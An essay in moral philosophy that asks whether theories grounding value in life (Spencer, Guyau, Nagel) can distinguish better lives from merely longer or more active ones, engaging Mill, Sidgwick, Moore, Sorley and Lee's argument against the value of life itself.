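# Can an Account of Value Based on Life Tell Better Lives from More Life?

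## Quantity of life, quality of life and the test between them

Philosophers have variously held that pleasure, knowledge, the satisfaction of desire or closeness to God is good in itself. Others say life is, and that a thing is good because it is alive, keeps something alive, or brings more vigour, power or health. Writers as different as the Victorian evolutionist Herbert Spencer, Friedrich Nietzsche and the mission doctor Albert Schweitzer have defended some version of this idea. Two imaginary lives illustrate a difficulty that all these theories face.

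Two women each live eighty years in good health. They sleep the same hours, raise the same number of children and use the same amount of energy. One works as a midwife, and the other copies figures from one ledger into another, only for her employer to burn both ledgers every evening. Nearly everyone would rather have the midwife's life. Someone who thinks that the good is life has to explain that preference or call it a mistake, and has little to explain it with, because the two women lived equally long and were equally active.

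Naturalism about value is the view that facts about value are natural facts, of the kind the sciences or ordinary observation can study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) describes the moral version as one of the most popular positions in its field, perhaps the most popular, though philosophers agree very little on what makes a fact "natural". A life-centred account of value holds that something is good because it is, preserves or furthers life, vital energy or biological flourishing. Flourishing here means doing well as a living thing of a certain kind, not merely surviving. Such accounts are usually naturalist, but they need not be, since a person could hold that life is good and deny that goodness is anything a biologist could measure.

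Every account of value based on life has a base measure, which is whatever there should be more of if the account is right, such as years lived, activity, energy used or power. Quality of life is then what makes one life or state better than another when both contain the same amount of the base measure, so what counts as quality depends on the measure. A vigorous decade and a sluggish one can differ only in quality if the measure is years, but the vigorous decade contains more if the measure is activity. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore (1922) drew the same distinction in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, where he pointed out that a very loud sound and a very soft one may be exactly alike in quality and differ only in degree.

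### Three demands

The quality test is the question whether a theory meets three demands, which go by the names discrimination, derivation and reach.

Discrimination means that the theory ranks states that are equal in the base measure. The midwife and the copyist both live eighty years, so they tie if we count only years. A theorist may accept the tie and hold that the two lives are equally good. That position is coherent, but it contradicts a judgement that most people hold with some confidence.

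Derivation means that the ordering follows from the theory's own account of life. If the theorist breaks the tie by observing that the midwife enjoys her days more, the ranking depends only on enjoyment, and a theorist who had never mentioned life could have ranked the two women the same way. Pleasure is here an imported standard, meaning a source of value that a theory uses to rank states but that its account of life does not supply.

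Reach is the range of comparisons that the ordering covers, whether within one life, between people, between species, or between living things and machines. A doctor who scores a patient's fitness each year against her fitness at thirty can tell that patient's good years from her bad ones. But the doctor can't tell from those scores whether the patient's best year was better than her neighbour's, let alone an oak's. This limited reach is a fault in a theory only if the theory claims to cover the wider comparisons.

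A ranking also has to be objective, in the sense that it does not depend on who does the ranking. As Moore saw, this requirement is easy to meet. He imagined a theory on which "better" means "better fitted to survive", which is objective because it does not depend on anyone's feelings. Yet a type of human being that is better under present conditions would be worse if conditions or the laws of nature were different. Moore concluded that people who defend "objective" value usually want something stronger, namely value that depends only on the intrinsic nature of the thing that has it. The quality test does not require that much. Survival under present conditions may serve as an objective standard, but it cannot rank the midwife and the copyist because they survive equally well.

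### Mill's judges and the objection to them

The best-known attempt to rank by quality concerns pleasure, and most of what philosophers have learned from it also applies to life. Hedonism is the view that pleasure alone is good in itself. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, concluded that the children's game of push-pin is as good as poetry if it gives the same quantity of pleasure. Critics called this a doctrine fit for pigs. Earlier hedonists had answered that the pleasures of the mind last longer, cost less and carry fewer risks. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill accepted this answer but thought it didn't go far enough. He held that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable than others as pleasures, regardless of their side benefits.

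To find out which pleasure is better, Mill appealed to people who know both kinds. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, regardless of any sense that they ought to, it is the more desirable. If they would keep it even though it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any quantity of the other, it is superior in quality. This is why he wrote that it is better to be "Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". He thought the fool disagrees only because he knows one side. Mill acknowledged that educated people sometimes sink into idleness and drink. He replied that some of them know better but act from weakness, and that others have already lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, which he compared to a tender plant. Where the judges differ, the majority decides. He added that quantity must be judged the same way, since only people who have felt two pains can tell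 which is sharper.

This procedure would easily rank the midwife's life against the copyist's, given a few people who had done both jobs. It could not rank a heron's life against an oak's, because nobody has lived both. It is also unclear what role the judges' preference plays. If it is evidence of a superiority that exists anyway, the ranking can be objective, but Mill then needs to explain what the superiority consists in. If the preference makes one pleasure better, the ranking depends on who the judges are.

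Henry Sidgwick, himself a hedonist, pressed the first of these worries in *The Methods of Ethics*. He conceded that much talk of quality is harmless because it is really about quantity. People call a pleasure low when pain accompanies or follows it, and a hedonist can subtract the pain. (Likewise, if a man dies before his sixties because of his riotous thirties, a theorist who counts years has already counted the loss.) But Sidgwick objected that anyone who ranks a less pleasant pleasure higher because it is nobler has brought in a "non-hedonistic ground of preference" and is no longer seeking pleasure alone. Later in the book he offered a way to check this, which is to consider the feeling apart from its causes, circumstances and effects. He could then find nothing in it to prefer except its pleasantness, so anyone who still prefers the less pleasant feeling must be preferring something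 in the conditions under which it arises.

Moore argued that if colour were the only good, there could be no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were somehow more of a colour. His chapter *Hedonism* also quotes at length from Plato's dialogue *Philebus*, in which Socrates offers Protarchus a life of the greatest pleasures without memory, knowledge or thought, so that he could not even know that he was pleased. Socrates calls this the life of an oyster, and Protarchus cannot bring himself to want it. Moore inferred that if pleasure is worth comparatively little without awareness of it, then pleasure is not the only good. This inference should worry those who base value on life even more than those who base it on pleasure, because an oyster is undoubtedly alive.

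Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, argues that Mill did not contradict himself. Fletcher compares a pleasure from reading Plato with a pleasure of the same intensity and duration from swinging on an office chair, and finds nothing in Moore's argument that prevents a hedonist from treating quality as an intrinsic property of each pleasure, like intensity and duration. Moore's own doctrine of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole can exceed the sum of the values of its parts, would also support Mill. If each pleasure has a value of 5 and the use of any mental faculty, by itself, has a value of 0, a pleasure together with the use of a higher faculty may be worth 10 and one together with the use of a lower faculty only 5, even though pleasure is still the only part with value of its own.

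Fletcher argues convincingly that qualitative hedonism is not contradictory. His argument does not show how to derive the extra value of higher pleasures, and he does not claim that it does. He defends the view as consistent "even if it is unmotivated and false". Nothing in the nature of pleasure accounts for the extra 5 points, so a defender of the view still has to explain why a pleasure of the higher faculty should get them, beyond calling the faculty higher.

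This creates a dilemma for any theory with a single base measure. Either the better life contains more of what is measured, so that its quality is really quantity, or it does not, and the theory needs a second standard. Plenty of philosophers already believe in several goods, so needing a second standard is awkward only for someone who claims that life by itself settles what is better.

Defenders of life-centred accounts have two replies that try to find the second standard within the idea of life. The first is that quality lies in how a life's activities are organised. The midwife's skills and days build on one another, whereas the copyist starts again each morning. This is initially plausible because organisation also distinguishes a living body from a heap of the same chemicals, so an account of life can hardly leave it out. The reply would explain where Fletcher's extra points come from,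 provided that more organisation is not just a further quantity and that the organisation that makes something alive is the same kind that makes a life good. The second reply is that quality depends on the form of life proper to a kind, so that humans and oaks each do well or badly by their own standard.

### Weights and strict priority

Whatever the source of a quality ranking, there are two main ways to represent it, and they have very different consequences.

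One way to combine quantity and quality is to multiply the amount of each kind of life by a weight for its quality and add the results: V = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …, where each q is an amount and each w a weight. If the midwife and the copyist both live 80 years, and a year has weight 1 for the midwife and 0.5 for the copyist, their lives come to 80 and 40. The copyist would catch up if she lived to 160. Weights always allow extra length to make up for lower quality in this way. Sidgwick described the same structure for pleasure. He held that if one pleasure is more intense than another in some definite ratio, the weaker one must balance the stronger once it has lasted long enough.

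Under strict priority, no amount of the lower kind makes up for a loss of the higher, as Mill's phrase about "any quantity" implies. Sidgwick did not think a hedonist had to rule this out. He noted that it would simplify the arithmetic, since one could treat the lower pleasures as practically non-existent wherever the higher were at stake. If we apply strict priority to living things and rank reflective life above plant life, one minute of a person's thought outranks a forest that stands for a million years.

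Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call one good strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and weakly superior if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Weak superiority sounds much easier to accept, since perhaps ten hours of poetry beat any amount of push-pin though a single hour does not. But this compromise is unstable, as Cato (2026) shows in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*. The reasoning is short if we assume full independence, which means that the value of swapping one item for another does not depend on what else is present. If one hour of poetry were no better than, say, a thousand hours of push-pin, we could swap ten hours of poetry one at a time and conclude that they are no better than ten thousand hours of push-pin. That contradicts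 the assumption that ten hours of poetry beat any amount of push-pin, so one hour must beat any amount as well.

Superiority also causes trouble when kinds of life shade into each other. A series of possible working years could begin with the midwife's and replace her work with copying, a few minutes at a time. If her kind of year is strongly superior to the copyist's, then somewhere in the series one kind of year must be at least weakly superior to its neighbour, though the two differ by only minutes. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz present results of this sort as a dilemma in which we must give up either superiority or the idea that it marks a radical difference. This is a real problem for theories of life, since biological differences often come in small steps.

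Neither device produces a standard. A theorist who chooses 0.5, or who ranks thought above growth, still has to explain where the figure or the order came from.

### The open question argument

A more famous objection to identifying the good with life is easy to confuse with the quality test. Moore, in the chapter *The Subject-Matter of Ethics* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), held that "good" stands for something simple that nobody can define. He allowed that all good things may share some further property, just as all yellow things reflect light of a certain kind, but he denied that naming this property tells us what "good" means. He called the mistake of thinking it does the naturalistic fallacy, and he found it in hedonists and in Spencer.

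Moore's main argument, the open question argument, applies to any proposed definition of "good", such as "what we desire to desire". A person who knows that we desire to desire something can still sensibly ask whether it is good. If the definition were correct, that question would be as idle as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The same argument applies to life, since "this makes for more life, but is it good?" seems to be a real question. Moore also used an older argument, that if "good" meant "pleasure", then "pleasure is good" would mean only that pleasure is pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell's Moral Philosophy* traces this older argument to Sidgwick and credits Moore with inventing the open question argument proper.

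The standard reply is that two words can differ in meaning and still name one property. "Water" and "H₂O" differ in meaning, and it took experiments to discover that water is H₂O. Goodness might likewise be identical to some natural property, even if we could never discover this by thinking about the word "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) sets out the answers to this reply. Derek Parfit, for one, argued that the idea of water is of whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in lakes and rivers, which leaves a gap for chemistry to fill, and he thought the idea of goodness has no such gap. More than a century of discussion has produced no consensus.

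The quality test does not depend on whether Moore's open question argument succeeds, because the test concerns how a theory ranks lives, not what "good" means. If goodness were the same property as length of life, as water is H₂O, Moore's argument would fail, but the midwife and the copyist would still tie. Conversely, a theory might rank the two women by a standard drawn wholly from its account of life and still be wrong to offer that standard as a definition of "good". Sidgwick's position also shows that the two issues are separate. He rejected naturalist definitions of the basic ethical terms before Moore did, so the open question argument does not apply to his view, yet he held that push-pin is as good as poetry when the pleasure is equal.

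## Spencer and Guyau: length, breadth and intensity of life

In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer tried to give morality a scientific basis because he thought moral rules were losing their religious authority and nothing had yet replaced it. He regarded this as the last and most important part of his life's work, and he published it out of order because he feared his health would fail before he reached it.

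Spencer begins with conduct in general, which he defines as acts adjusted to ends. This excludes purposeless movements such as those of an epileptic in a fit. Animals differ in how well their acts serve their ends. A single-celled creature swims about at random until it starves or is swallowed, usually within hours. A rotifer, a slightly larger aquatic animal, lives longer because it whirls food towards itself, grips a surface with its tail and contracts when threatened. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself with its tusks and feet, and lives far longer. Up to this point, better conduct is simply conduct that makes an animal live longer.

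But Spencer saw that ranking lives by length alone gives the wrong order. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish, because its shell protects it from nearly all dangers and its food arrives in the water it draws in, while the cuttlefish has to cope with many more situations. Yet the oyster's "sum of vital activities" in any given period is far smaller. A worm may likewise outlive many insects while undergoing fewer of the changes that make up life. Spencer therefore estimates life by "multiplying its length into its breadth", where breadth is the amount of activity going on at any one time.

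Spencer measures a life by its length multiplied by its breadth, which gives the total activity in it. Breadth would be a quality if the base measure were years, but here it is part of the quantity. The cuttlefish ranks above the oyster because its life contains more activity. Two lives with the same total rank equally, whatever activities fill them. An oyster that lived long enough would also rank above any cuttlefish (the philosopher Roger Crisp later used a very long-lived oyster in a well-known thought experiment).

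### Counting acts

Suppose that an oyster lives 20 years and performs 100 acts a day, while a cuttlefish lives 2 years and performs 1,500 a day. Multiplying years by daily acts gives the oyster 2,000 and the cuttlefish 3,000, so by this measure the cuttlefish has lived more. But the result depends on how finely we count acts. If the oyster shuts its shell against a crab and opens it again later, we can count one act of self-defence or two acts, a closing and an opening. If counting the oyster's acts more finely brings its total to 200 a day, it scores 4,000 and has lived more than the cuttlefish, although nothing about either animal has changed.

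The cuttlefish deserves the finer count too, but this may not restore the order, because a finer count need not raise both totals in the same proportion. Doubling the cuttlefish's total to 6,000 would put it ahead again, but adding only a quarter, for a total of 3,750, would leave it behind. This is worse than ordinary imprecision, because the way we count acts can change which of two animals counts as having lived more, whereas the choice of temperature scale doesn't affect which of two rooms counts as warmer.

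Spencer needs to count acts, and biology does not settle how. A physiologist can record heartbeats, muscle contractions or oxygen use, but Spencer tells acts apart by the ends they serve. Ends nest inside one another, as he recognises when he credits civilised people with many minor ends that serve their major ones, so a meal could be one act or several hundred. He is also inconsistent about what he counts. For the oyster it is vital activities, for the worm it is the changes that constitute life, and for human beings it is thought, feeling and action. When he defines conduct he excludes what happens inside the body, but digestion is surely a vital activity. Tiny hairs on an oyster's gills beat many times a second to move water, and if each beat counts, the oyster's total is enormous. A defender could measure something physical, such as energy, instead of counting acts, but that would be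 a different theory.

The lack of a rule did the most harm where Spencer compared people. He held that "civilized" lives exceed "savage" ones in both length and breadth, and he wrote of higher and lower races. As evidence, he says that the civilized man eats cleaner and more varied food at regular times, wears clothes suited to the weather and lives in a mansion rather than under boughs and grass. He also carries on trade, professions and political campaigns, and Spencer claims that the lower races have nothing analogous. These are the occupations of a Victorian of some means. Spencer does not count the acts of a hunter who reads tracks, remembers when dozens of plants bear fruit and keeps up obligations to a large family, or those of a mill hand who repeats one movement all day. Since nobody made such a count, the ranking cannot have come from one. Spencer took it for granted who stood higher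 and described the measure so that it would give that result.

In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore found a similar assumption in the popular understanding of Darwin. People supposed that evolution runs from lower to higher, and that the higher human races, "ourselves for example", tend to outlive the lower. Moore took the native peoples of North America as his example and commented that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us". Darwin's theory explains why some varieties persist in given surroundings and others die out, and the "fittest" are only the fittest to survive. If the earth cooled, a species that we think infinitely lower than ourselves might outlast us, and the theory would explain that equally well without implying that the survivor is higher.

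### Offspring and peaceful societies

Spencer wants to increase the life of a creature's offspring as well as its own. Single-celled animals reproduce by dividing, which he would not call conduct, but some male fish guard the eggs, birds feed their broods, and human parents train their children for years. He holds that care for offspring and care for oneself evolve together, because the same improvements in organisation make both possible.

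Even then, Spencer thinks, conduct falls short as long as one creature succeeds only because another fails. A hawk keeps itself and its brood alive by killing many small birds, and those birds feed their own young on worms and larvae. He infers that conduct can reach its highest form only in permanently peaceful societies, and that it improves when people also help one another. He considers conduct best when it achieves "the greatest totality of life in self, in offspring, and in fellow men".

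This extension plausibly follows from the measure. If more life is better, war wastes it, and cooperation lets everyone do more. The extension also separates the midwife from the copyist, because only the midwife adds to other people's lives, those of mothers and babies. But it ranks only what the two women do for others and leaves open whether the midwife's life is the better one to live. It also counts only how much life she adds. If every child she delivered grew up to copy ledgers for burning, at the same pace and for as many years as other people work, her score would not change.

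The three totals can conflict. Spencer gives the example of a man who keeps lending money to a friend until he has ruined himself, and whom people blame for carrying self-sacrifice too far. He devotes four later chapters to the rival claims of egoism and altruism, the last of them called "Conciliation". If more life is the standard, it should be possible to calculate when the lender's loss exceeds the friend's gain, but that would first require deciding how to count both men's acts. The small birds are not counted at all, since they are not "fellow men". Spencer uses his measure to rank lives from microscopic animals to merchants, but includes only human beings when he says whose lives people should increase.

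Moore questioned whether Spencer had shown any of this to be good. Spencer ends his second chapter, *The Evolution of Conduct*, by announcing that conduct gains "ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more cooperative. Moore replied that Spencer had argued there only that such conduct is more evolved. It may also be better, but that is a separate claim that needs its own argument. Moore's open question argument is aimed at the same gap between "more evolved" and "better", but one can see the gap without accepting his view that "good" is indefinable. Someone who judges that evolution has been progress has already used a standard of what is better, so that standard can't come from the history of evolution.

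### A surplus of agreeable feeling

In his third chapter Spencer adds that we can call conduct good because it furthers life only if we assume that life is worth living. A pessimist who thinks that existence is a misfortune will call the same conduct bad. Yet pessimists and optimists, as Spencer understands them, disagree only about whether life brings more pain or more pleasure. He infers that everyone accepts that life is good if it brings more pleasure than pain and bad if it does not.

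Spencer supports the principle by imagining that actions had the opposite effects. If gashes and bruises felt pleasant and left people better able to work, we would not regard assault as we do now. If nursing the sick always increased their pain, we would blame the nurse. He concludes that "the good is universally the pleasurable".

According to Moore, this leaves Spencer with two standards. Spencer concludes that more evolved conduct is better simply because it produces more life and life is pleasant on balance. But producing more life is only one way to produce more pleasure. Suppose a small, vigorous population has 100 units of life with 10 units of pleasure in each, while a vast one has 5,000 units of life with 0.1 in each. Life is pleasant on balance in both. The vast population has fifty times as much life but half as much pleasure, 500 units against 1,000. If pleasure is the only good,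 Spencer has to prefer the small population and the less evolved conduct that goes with it. If he prefers the vast one, he must value quantity of life for its own sake and treat pleasure merely as a condition that life has to meet. Moore thought Spencer's position implied that a larger quantity of life is better than a smaller one containing the same amount of pleasure.

Sidgwick's argument against Mill implies that anyone who prefers the larger life even though it is no more pleasant is no longer a hedonist. Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that if all life were as little desirable as some parts of his own had been, he would think every tendency to preserve it was bad.

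Both options are awkward for someone who bases value on life. If pleasure is the only good, life is a means to it, and the ranking of lives rests entirely on a standard brought in from outside. The cuttlefish would then outrank the oyster only if its life were more pleasant, and Spencer offers no evidence about that. If pleasure is only a condition, the account still centres on life, but only the amount of life counts among lives that meet the condition, so a barely pleasant life and a delightful one rank equally if they contain the same number of acts.

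On a more charitable reading, which Moore took to be Spencer's main view, pleasure is the sole good and the direction of evolution is the best guide to getting it. This view is consistent, but it requires that more evolved lives are always pleasanter on the whole, which Moore called an extremely difficult generalisation to prove. Sorley, in *On the Ethics of Naturalism* (1885), had already looked for evidence and concluded that life and pleasure do not advance in proportion, or even always together.

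### Variety, complexity and "more life"

Spencer's definition of life suggests another way to rank lives that contain the same number of acts. In *The Evolution of Conduct* he repeats his earlier definition of life as a "definite combination of heterogeneous changes, both simultaneous and successive", which correspond to what happens outside the organism. "Heterogeneous" means varied, so a varied life would be more fully a life than a monotonous one of the same length and pace. The midwife's life would therefore rank above the copyist's, because she meets a new difficulty at every birth while his work never changes. The proposal achieves discrimination, and it also has a good claim to derivation, because variety is part of Spencer's definition of life.

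In his chapter on the evolutionist end, Sorley quotes a biologist's remark that the tapeworm is as well organised for its purposes as human beings are for theirs, so adaptation to surroundings cannot make one species higher than another. Biologists call an animal higher when its organs are more specialised. Spencer applies this idea to conduct and holds that more complex motives have generally had more authority.

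Sorley gives counterexamples to the rule that the more complex motive is the better guide. Spencer would approve of a Briton who sympathised with the Zulus or Afghans whom British forces had invaded, but concern for "British interests" was the more complex feeling, because it combined commerce, the balance of power and national prestige. Elaborate casuistry that argues someone out of an ordinary duty is likewise more refined than the sense of duty it defeats. Complexity can also favour opposite ways of living, since a person develops most fully by using all her faculties, while a society becomes more complex when each member keeps to the work she does best. Sorley notes that Spencer retreated to saying that complex motives are the better guide "on the average". A standard other than complexity is then needed to identify the exceptions.

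If complexity fails, "more life" might serve as the standard by itself. Sorley asks what it would measure, since a phrase like "greatest totality of life" implies that life has a measurable quantity. A biological definition has to fit everything that lives, so it is too general for judging between ways of living. Replacing "life" with "health" adds nothing, because a healthy life is a vigorous and lasting one, which is what an increase of life already meant.

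Sorley then considers people's most persistent impulses as a standard, on the theory that natural selection has preserved the impulses that served life. He objects, borrowing a remark of Darwin's, that the wish for another man's property is as persistent as any desire one can name. Conformity to type does no better. A typical bow is one that shoots far and true, because archers want that from a bow, but no comparable purpose settles what a typical human being is. The best standard Sorley can find is a harmony among a person's strongest tendencies. These are left over from what worked for our ancestors, so the ideal reflects the past, and he sums it up in a mock beatitude, "Blessed is he that continueth where he is."

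This last step is a little hasty, because a person who harmonizes her inherited impulses may live quite unlike any ancestor. But Sorley's more basic point still holds. He doubts that evolution, which works through conflict, can supply the demand for harmony, and evolution certainly does not show which impulses should give way.

### Guyau's most intensive and extensive life

The French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau proposed a theory similar to Spencer's in *Outline of a Morality Without Obligation or Sanction* (1885), but he did not make pleasure the test. In *Ethics*, the Russian anarchist Kropotkin (1924) described him as wanting to free morality from divine revelation, outside coercion and the striving for happiness on which utilitarians base it. In the preface to the French original, *Esquisse d'une morale sans obligation ni sanction*, Guyau agrees with Spencer that the motive of conduct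 is the most intense, broadest and most varied life, but disagrees with him about how to reconcile the individual's life with society's.

Guyau thinks that hedonists have mistaken the end of action for its cause. They look at conscious aims, but most of what moves people is unconscious and at work before they have any pleasure in view. As Guyau puts it, "Living is not calculating, it is acting". Ansell-Pearson (2015) explains in *Beyond Obligation?* that a living thing accumulates force, which presses to be used. If something obstructs this force, the creature feels desire or aversion. It feels pleasure when the desire succeeds and pain when something opposes the desire. For example, a child who has sat still all morning runs across the playground because she has energy to use, and she enjoys running as a result.

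This is plausible as psychology, and it saves Guyau from Spencer's trouble with two standards. But the cause of an action is not a standard for judging it. Knowing that hunger makes people eat doesn't help us judge which meals are good. *La morale selon Guyau*, a French study of his ethics, notes that in an earlier book Guyau had separated explaining conduct from prescribing it, and had thought that only the explaining could be scientific. It adds that he does not seem to keep to this distinction in the *Esquisse*. He does offer one rule, that a larger and more complete life should regulate a smaller and less complete one. To apply it, we need to know what makes one life larger than another.

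### Is intensity a quality?

Differences in intensity may be only differences of degree, like loudness in Moore's example, even though intensity sounds like a quality. Ansell-Pearson's account suggests that Guyau's intensity is also an amount. Increasing the intensity of life means enlarging the range of activity in all its forms, as far as a person's strength can renew itself, which is very close to Spencer's breadth. Guyau ranks thought highly because it is condensed action, again a large amount of activity in a small space.

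His most striking example has the same difficulty. Guyau holds that giving up one's life can expand it, since a person may prefer a burst of exaltation to years of ordinary existence and can "concentrate a life in a moment of love and sacrifice". If he is comparing amounts of life, an hour that held as much as thirty ordinary years would have to be about 263,000 times as intense, because thirty years contain about that many hours. Nobody has a scale of vitality on which that figure means anything. If he is not comparing amounts, he must think that the hour is better in kind, presumably because of the love and sacrifice, since a man who joins a lynching may feel just as exalted for an hour.

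Guyau also admires qualities that are not amounts. His superior being unites delicate feeling with a strong will, and he thinks that a person who does not act on his highest thought is at war with himself. This inner unity concerns how a life is organised, so it could distinguish two equally active lives. But a single-minded tyrant may have no inner conflict, so inner unity would not distinguish good lives from bad ones.

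### Intense cruelty and quiet kindness

If intensity is the standard, a torturer appears to have a better life than a night nurse. The torturer plans carefully, runs risks and is thrilled by his power. The nurse sits for hours beside a dying stranger, does little except hold his hand, and goes home tired.

Guyau answers with a principle he takes from biology, that life is both nutrition and production, so that to live is to spend as well as to acquire. A living thing gives out because it has taken in, most plainly in reproduction. He calls the corresponding tendency in human beings moral fecundity. He thinks that people need to share their joys and pains, and that intelligence can no more be shut up than a flame can. He also believes that evolution is steadily making pleasures more social. In the title of one chapter of the *Esquisse*, he states that the highest intensity of life has its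 widest expansion as a necessary correlative. Pure egoism is therefore "a mutilation of the self", and Guyau can say that the torturer, despite his excitement, is less alive than he seems.

The idea of fecundity is more promising than anything in Spencer, because it is an attempt to find concern for others within life itself. It also gives a direct reason to rank the midwife above the copyist, since she spends her strength on other people and the copyist's work is burned every evening.

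The argument has some force against a miser or a recluse, but the torturer is neither. He needs other people, he has to read their feelings closely in order to hurt them, and he may work in cheerful company. Guyau writes that we are "invaders and invaded on all sides", and invasion is a kind of expansion. To exclude this kind, Guyau needs to show that life expands by giving and not by taking over.

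Biological fertility does not show this. Spencer mentions that a cod has to spawn a million eggs for two of the young to reach breeding age, and he ranks the cod far below the elephant, which produces very few calves and looks after them for years. If fecundity were a matter of output, the cod would rank above the elephant. Guyau plainly means giving that benefits the recipient. But then the benefit makes the giving good, and he has not said in his account of life what a benefit is.

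Guyau also makes a factual claim, that expansion towards others keeps pace with intensity. In the wording Ansell-Pearson quotes, expansion is "almost in direct ratio" to intensity, which leaves room for exceptions, and the torturer may be one. Guyau accepts that a person can also go wrong in the other direction, by living so much for others that he neglects himself, so more expansion is not always better. He also accepts that individuals still come into conflict in the struggle for life. To explain why someone would then sacrifice himself without a binding moral law, he appeals to the love of risk, which bank robbers also have.

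Ansell-Pearson finds a related worry in Nietzsche's reading of the book, which is that Guyau may have put into nature the ideal of generosity he claims to find there. Nietzsche wrote in the margins of his copy that life is will to power, a view that supports a quite different ranking of lives.

Guyau accepted that his science could not settle every case. In the preface to the *Esquisse*, he compares the moralist to a climber who enters cloud below the summit, and says that moralists should admit where a scientific morality has nothing to prescribe. There, he tells readers to consult their deepest instincts, their liveliest sympathies and their most normal and human aversions. Most people who do so will rank the nurse above the torturer without hesitation, and without needing to know which of them lived more intensely.

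## Is being alive good in itself? The argument from long empty lives

Spencer and Guyau tried to rank lives by life alone. A more modest view accepts that pleasure, friendship and knowledge make a life better and that pain makes it worse, but adds that being alive is good too, whatever the life contains. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel came to this view in stages. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, observed that perception, desire, activity and thought are so general that they help to constitute human life, and that people widely regard them as great benefits even though they make misery possible as well as happiness. In an expanded version of the essay, he wrote that if we set aside everything in a person's experience that makes her life better or worse, what remains is "not merely neutral: it is emphatically positive". For Nagel, a life can therefore be worth living even when the bad in it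 outweighs the good, because experience itself adds enough good to make up the difference.

By "life" Nagel meant conscious life, not just biological survival. He pointed out that almost everyone would be indifferent to whether they died now or fell into a coma now and died twenty years later without waking. Someone who thought a living body good in itself would have to prefer the coma, since it contains twenty more years of life. Nagel therefore measured the basic good by time spent conscious, and he thought more of it was better than less. He said Bach had more of this good than Schubert simply because Bach lived longer.

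The main reason to think that being alive is good in itself is that some lives seem worth living although they contain more bad than good. Imagine a widower with painful arthritis who sleeps badly and sees few people. His pain and boredom might well outweigh his pleasures, yet he is glad to be alive and does not seem to be mistaken.

Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness* (2019), supports the idea with an imaginary choice. You can have a medical procedure today that will permanently end your conscious experience overnight but keep your thinking and motivation as close as possible to how they are now, making you what philosophers call a zombie. Or you can stay conscious but have considerably more pain and frustration than pleasure and satisfaction from now on. Kriegel expects most people to choose to stay conscious, as long as the pain is not overwhelming, and infers that we value being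 conscious as such.

Most readers will think that they would stay conscious too, but the choice does not isolate consciousness as well as Kriegel needs. A person who stays conscious also keeps the experience of understanding a proof or recognising her children, and such experiences may be good without being pleasant. Kriegel himself mentions a theory on which self-understanding and novelty are goods of experience alongside pleasure. If that theory is right, her life may contain more good than bad, and consciousness may be only a precondition for those goods. The same explanation would fit the intuition that a zombie's life is never good or bad for the zombie, which Kriegel discusses later in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*. He considers five explanations of this intuition and finds considerable drawbacks in each.

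Even if being conscious is good in itself, this does little to rank lives. The midwife and the copyist are conscious for equally long, so being alive adds the same amount to both lives, and any difference between them has to come from what the lives contain. Similarly, in one of Nagel's own examples, a brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the mental condition of a contented infant. He may be conscious for as many years as he would have been otherwise, but Nagel considers the injury a severe misfortune for him. Nagel explains the misfortune by the contrast with the man's past and with what he could have become, not by the value of experience itself.

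### Lee's three lives

The view may be true even so, and then we need to know how much being alive is worth compared with everything else. Lee, in *The Neutrality of Life* (2022), argues that no answer is acceptable. He treats the value of a life as a sum:

value of a life = value of its contents + value of life itself

The contents are all the goods and bads in the life, on whatever theory of good and bad one prefers. A life is worth living if the sum is above zero. Lee then asks how the second term depends on the length of the life and tests each answer on three cases.

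Lee argues that life itself is not good by comparing three lives. Paradise is an excellent life of normal length. Eternity lasts indefinitely but is empty, with neutral experiences of grey and no pleasure, pain, desires, knowledge or friends. Swift Hell is an awful life that lasts one minute. Lee's premises are that Paradise is better than Eternity, that Swift Hell is not worth living, and that if life itself is good, one of the first two premises must be false. Few people will dispute the first two, so most of his paper defends the third.

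Nagel's comparison of Bach and Schubert suggests that every year of life adds the same value, *a*. On this linear version, the value of life itself is *a* × length. Eternity then has infinite value, so it is better than Paradise, whose value is finite.

The argument also works with finite lives. Suppose that *a*, the value of a year of life itself, is 1 and that the contents of Paradise are worth 100 a year. Over 73 years, which Lee takes from a United Nations estimate of life expectancy, the contents come to 7,300 and life itself adds 73, for a total of 7,373. An empty life of 7,374 years scores 7,374, so it is better. If *a* is smaller, the empty life only has to be longer. When *a* is 0.01, Paradise scores 7,300.73, and an empty life of 730,074 years scores 7,300.74.

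A defender might reply that adding up small amounts of value always causes trouble. Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, for instance, is that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better one of far more people whose lives are barely worth living. Lee answers that the cases differ. Parfit stipulates that the lives in the larger population are worth living, so nobody can avoid his conclusion by denying that. But we can deny that a year of grey is worth anything, because that is what is in dispute.

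The linear version also makes Parfit's problem worse. If the contents of an unhappy life are worth −0.5 a year and life itself adds 1, then 73 such years are worth 36.5. If we add up the value of different people's lives, 203 of these unhappy lives are worth 7,409.5, which is more than one life in Paradise, even though each contains more bad than good.

The simplest repair is to give being alive a fixed value, *b*, however long one lives. An eternal empty life is then worth only *b*. But *b* has to be large enough to outweigh the badness of an entire unhappy life. If the contents of such a life are worth −1 a year for 73 years, *b* must be more than 73, say 74. Now consider a one-minute life whose contents are also worth −73. Its total value is 74 − 73 = 1, so on this view it is worth living, even though that minute is as bad as all 38,368,800 minutes of the unhappy life combined. Lee concludes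 that the fixed version is false, and it is hard to disagree.

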